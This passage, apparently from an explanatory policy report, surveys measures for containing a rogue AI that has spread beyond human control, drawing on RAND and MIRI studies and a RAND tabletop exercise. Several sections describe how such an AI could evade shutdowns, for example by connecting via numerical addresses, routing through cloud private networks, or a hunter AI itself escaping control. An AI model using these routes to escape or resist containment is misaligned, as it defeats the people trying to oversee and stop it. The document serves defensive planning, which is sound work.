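Anthropic could also run the model internally. During the suspension it trained a new safety filter and found that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also described what Fable 5 might still reveal in the remaining cases, which would be hard to know without running the model. US government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. The directive limited who could use the models, and Anthropic's account contains no sign that the company had to switch them off internally.

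The suspension stopped computation for customers as well as their traffic, because a hosted model doesn't run for a customer when the platform refuses the request. It did not stop the operator from running the model for its own purposes. An authority worried about what the model might do inside the company would need a stronger measure.

### When the operator refuses or has lost control

A suspension requires an operator who controls the model and is willing to turn requests away. Several researchers have considered what options would remain if a rogue AI, meaning one outside human control, had copied itself to computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Vermeer (2025) of the American policy research organisation RAND, examines measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. *Technical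 Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes an appendix on emergency shutdown. It is by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

Their proposals differ in whether they would stop the AI's computation or only its traffic:

| Measure | Computation | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the DNS root servers | Continues | New lookups gradually fail |
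| Withdraw the largest carriers' routes | Continues | Most paths between networks disappear |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Continues | Slows, and may stop in some places |
| Disconnect one data centre | Continues inside | Stops at that site |
| Cut a data centre's power, including its generators | Stops at that site | Stops at that site |
| Cause an electromagnetic pulse | Stops where it disables machines or their power | Stops where it disables network equipment |
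| Release programs that compete for processors | Slows if they succeed | Continues |
| Release an AI that hunts and deletes copies | Stops wherever it succeeds | Continues |

### Shutting down DNS

Nine of the 12 organisations that run the DNS root servers, where lookups start, are headquartered in the United States. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore considers an attack on DNS more feasible than one on BGP, although it would still require controlling all 12 operators at once.

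The effect would be slow because resolvers store answers, and Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. Some network administrators keep a copy of the whole root file, so their resolvers would work for longer. Resolvers that use expired answers, as RFC 8767 allows, could keep answering for up to three more days for names they have stored.

Vermeer's main objection is that an AI could connect by numerical address, without using DNS. This objection is convincing because the AI would not need to be especially clever. In Allman's study of household traffic, file-sharing programs and cheap devices already made connections without looking up a name. Losing DNS would affect people much more, since few know the numerical address of their bank's or hospital's website.

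### Withdrawing the main routes

The internet's largest carriers, called Tier 1 networks, can reach every other network through agreements to exchange traffic with each other for free. Vermeer estimates that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew all their BGP routes at once. The carriers could also prolong the outage by ignoring withdrawals from other networks, as one large carrier did by accident in 2020.

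The United States could not easily arrange this alone. There is no official list of Tier 1 networks, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably outside the country. Other networks might also detect the sudden change and automatically reverse or filter it.

Another method would attack the certificates that some networks use to check BGP announcements. Five regional registries are at the root of that system, so there are fewer organisations to control. But the change would not affect networks that do not check the certificates. In a 2022 survey of organisations interested in routing security, only 15% had reviewed or tested the stricter system that this attack needs.

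Vermeer also doubts that the withdrawal would contain a capable AI, which might set up new routes through smaller networks and private connections. Setting up routes is harder than avoiding DNS. A program can use a numerical address without anyone's help, but to get past a network that discards its packets, it must control equipment there or find another route.

The private networks of cloud companies, such as the one that carries Bedrock requests between regions, are a bigger gap. An AI with access to servers in several regions of one cloud might move between them without using a Tier 1 carrier. The authority would need the cloud company's help to close that path, and a company willing to help could stop the servers instead.

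### Pulling out the cables

Networks also connect directly to each other in buildings called internet exchange points. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 of these, and over 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic.

A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic could still use satellites, links within countries and private cables that bypass the exchanges. Vermeer concludes that the disconnection would slow the internet but not stop it.

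Vermeer describes all of these network measures as ways to contain a rogue AI, not to eradicate it. People would still have to find and stop the machines, and coordinate that work without the internet. Facebook's engineers faced a small version of this problem in 2021, when the outage that cut off their users also cut off their own remote access to the data centres.

### Aiming at the machines

An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground would attack the hardware by inducing high voltages in wires, which can destroy the electronics connected to them. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces a field above 75% of its maximum strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150.

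Even then, many servers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres often offer similar shielding. The power grid, which people also depend on, would probably suffer more than the servers. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a war. Vermeer considers the method a last resort at best, and thinks cutting the power to a data centre or region would be better if authorities know which one to target.

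Software might do less damage. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing time a rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would delete any copies of the rogue AI it found. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could break into. But both tools are speculative, and a hunter given enough independence to succeed might itself escape control.

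Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a rogue AI that runs only in data centres, once someone has found those data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that has spread to personal computers. They list electromagnetic weapons, cyber weapons and cutting off parts of the power grid only as subjects for further research.

One proposal is to trace a rogue AI through its IP address, but an address often identifies the entry point to a service, such as Google's global load balancer, rather than the server that handles the requests. Investigators would need the provider's records to learn which machines were involved. They would also have to trace the AI while its connections still worked, so cutting off the internet too early could prevent them from finding those machines.

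### A simulated emergency

RAND has also asked officials and analysts what they would do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which groups of 11 to 14 people played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

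The players wanted to prepare for a conflict if they thought China was behind the attack, but wanted China's help to contain a rogue AI if they thought one was responsible. They identified a few measures that made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over.

Computers at an isolated site would keep running, as they did in Oregon, but an AI there could no longer send copies of itself elsewhere or attack outside systems. Investigators would also have a running copy to examine, and players in all four exercises wanted a quick way to analyse such an AI.

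Players in every exercise also wanted to shut down vulnerable robots, vehicles and control systems, but thought the US government was poorly equipped to do so. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to turn off only those. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an attacker might disable a software switch.

These are opinions from players in an invented crisis, so they don't show what would work. The scenario assumed that the AI had already spread around the world, which made the players' pessimism about stopping it almost inevitable. Their uncertainty about what to unplug is more informative, because many of them held or had held jobs in which they might have to make that decision.

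### The case for partial measures

Stopping only an AI's traffic can still prevent a great deal of harm. An AI that attacks a water system from a server in another country needs a connection to that system. Losing the connection stops the attack even if the server keeps running, unless the AI has already placed a program inside the water system.

Slower connections also make it harder for an AI to copy itself. If its files take up one terabyte, a copy takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. Disabling the largest exchanges might therefore delay new copies considerably, even if some traffic still got through. It would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, because a short text message needs almost no capacity.

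Vermeer assumes a system that could survive without human maintenance and find its way around broken networks. A dangerous system might be less capable than that and depend on one cloud account or a list of domain names. Blocking those could disable it, or at least give people time to find its servers. Barnett and colleagues also propose stricter identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms, to make it harder for a rogue AI to rent new machines or earn money.

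However, a global network shutdown would certainly cause damage, and its benefit is uncertain. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose connections they need, and so would the people trying to stop the AI. Vermeer judges an electromagnetic pulse by whether it would hurt the AI's ability to cause harm more than people's ability to respond. The same test counts against shutting down the DNS root servers, because people need DNS far more than an AI does.

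Vermeer suggests sending out a hunter AI first and then shutting down the internet to limit any further spread. The hunter needs the network to reach its targets, so this order makes sense, but it leaves the rogue AI free to copy itself until the shutdown. If the authorities already know which data centres the rogue AI occupies, they can avoid this trade-off by disconnecting and powering down those sites at the same time.

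Vermeer argues that governments could respond faster and more precisely if they agreed on a plan before a crisis. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres or installing controls in them that can switch chips off. But they judge that chips that can securely report their own location do not yet exist, even as working prototypes.
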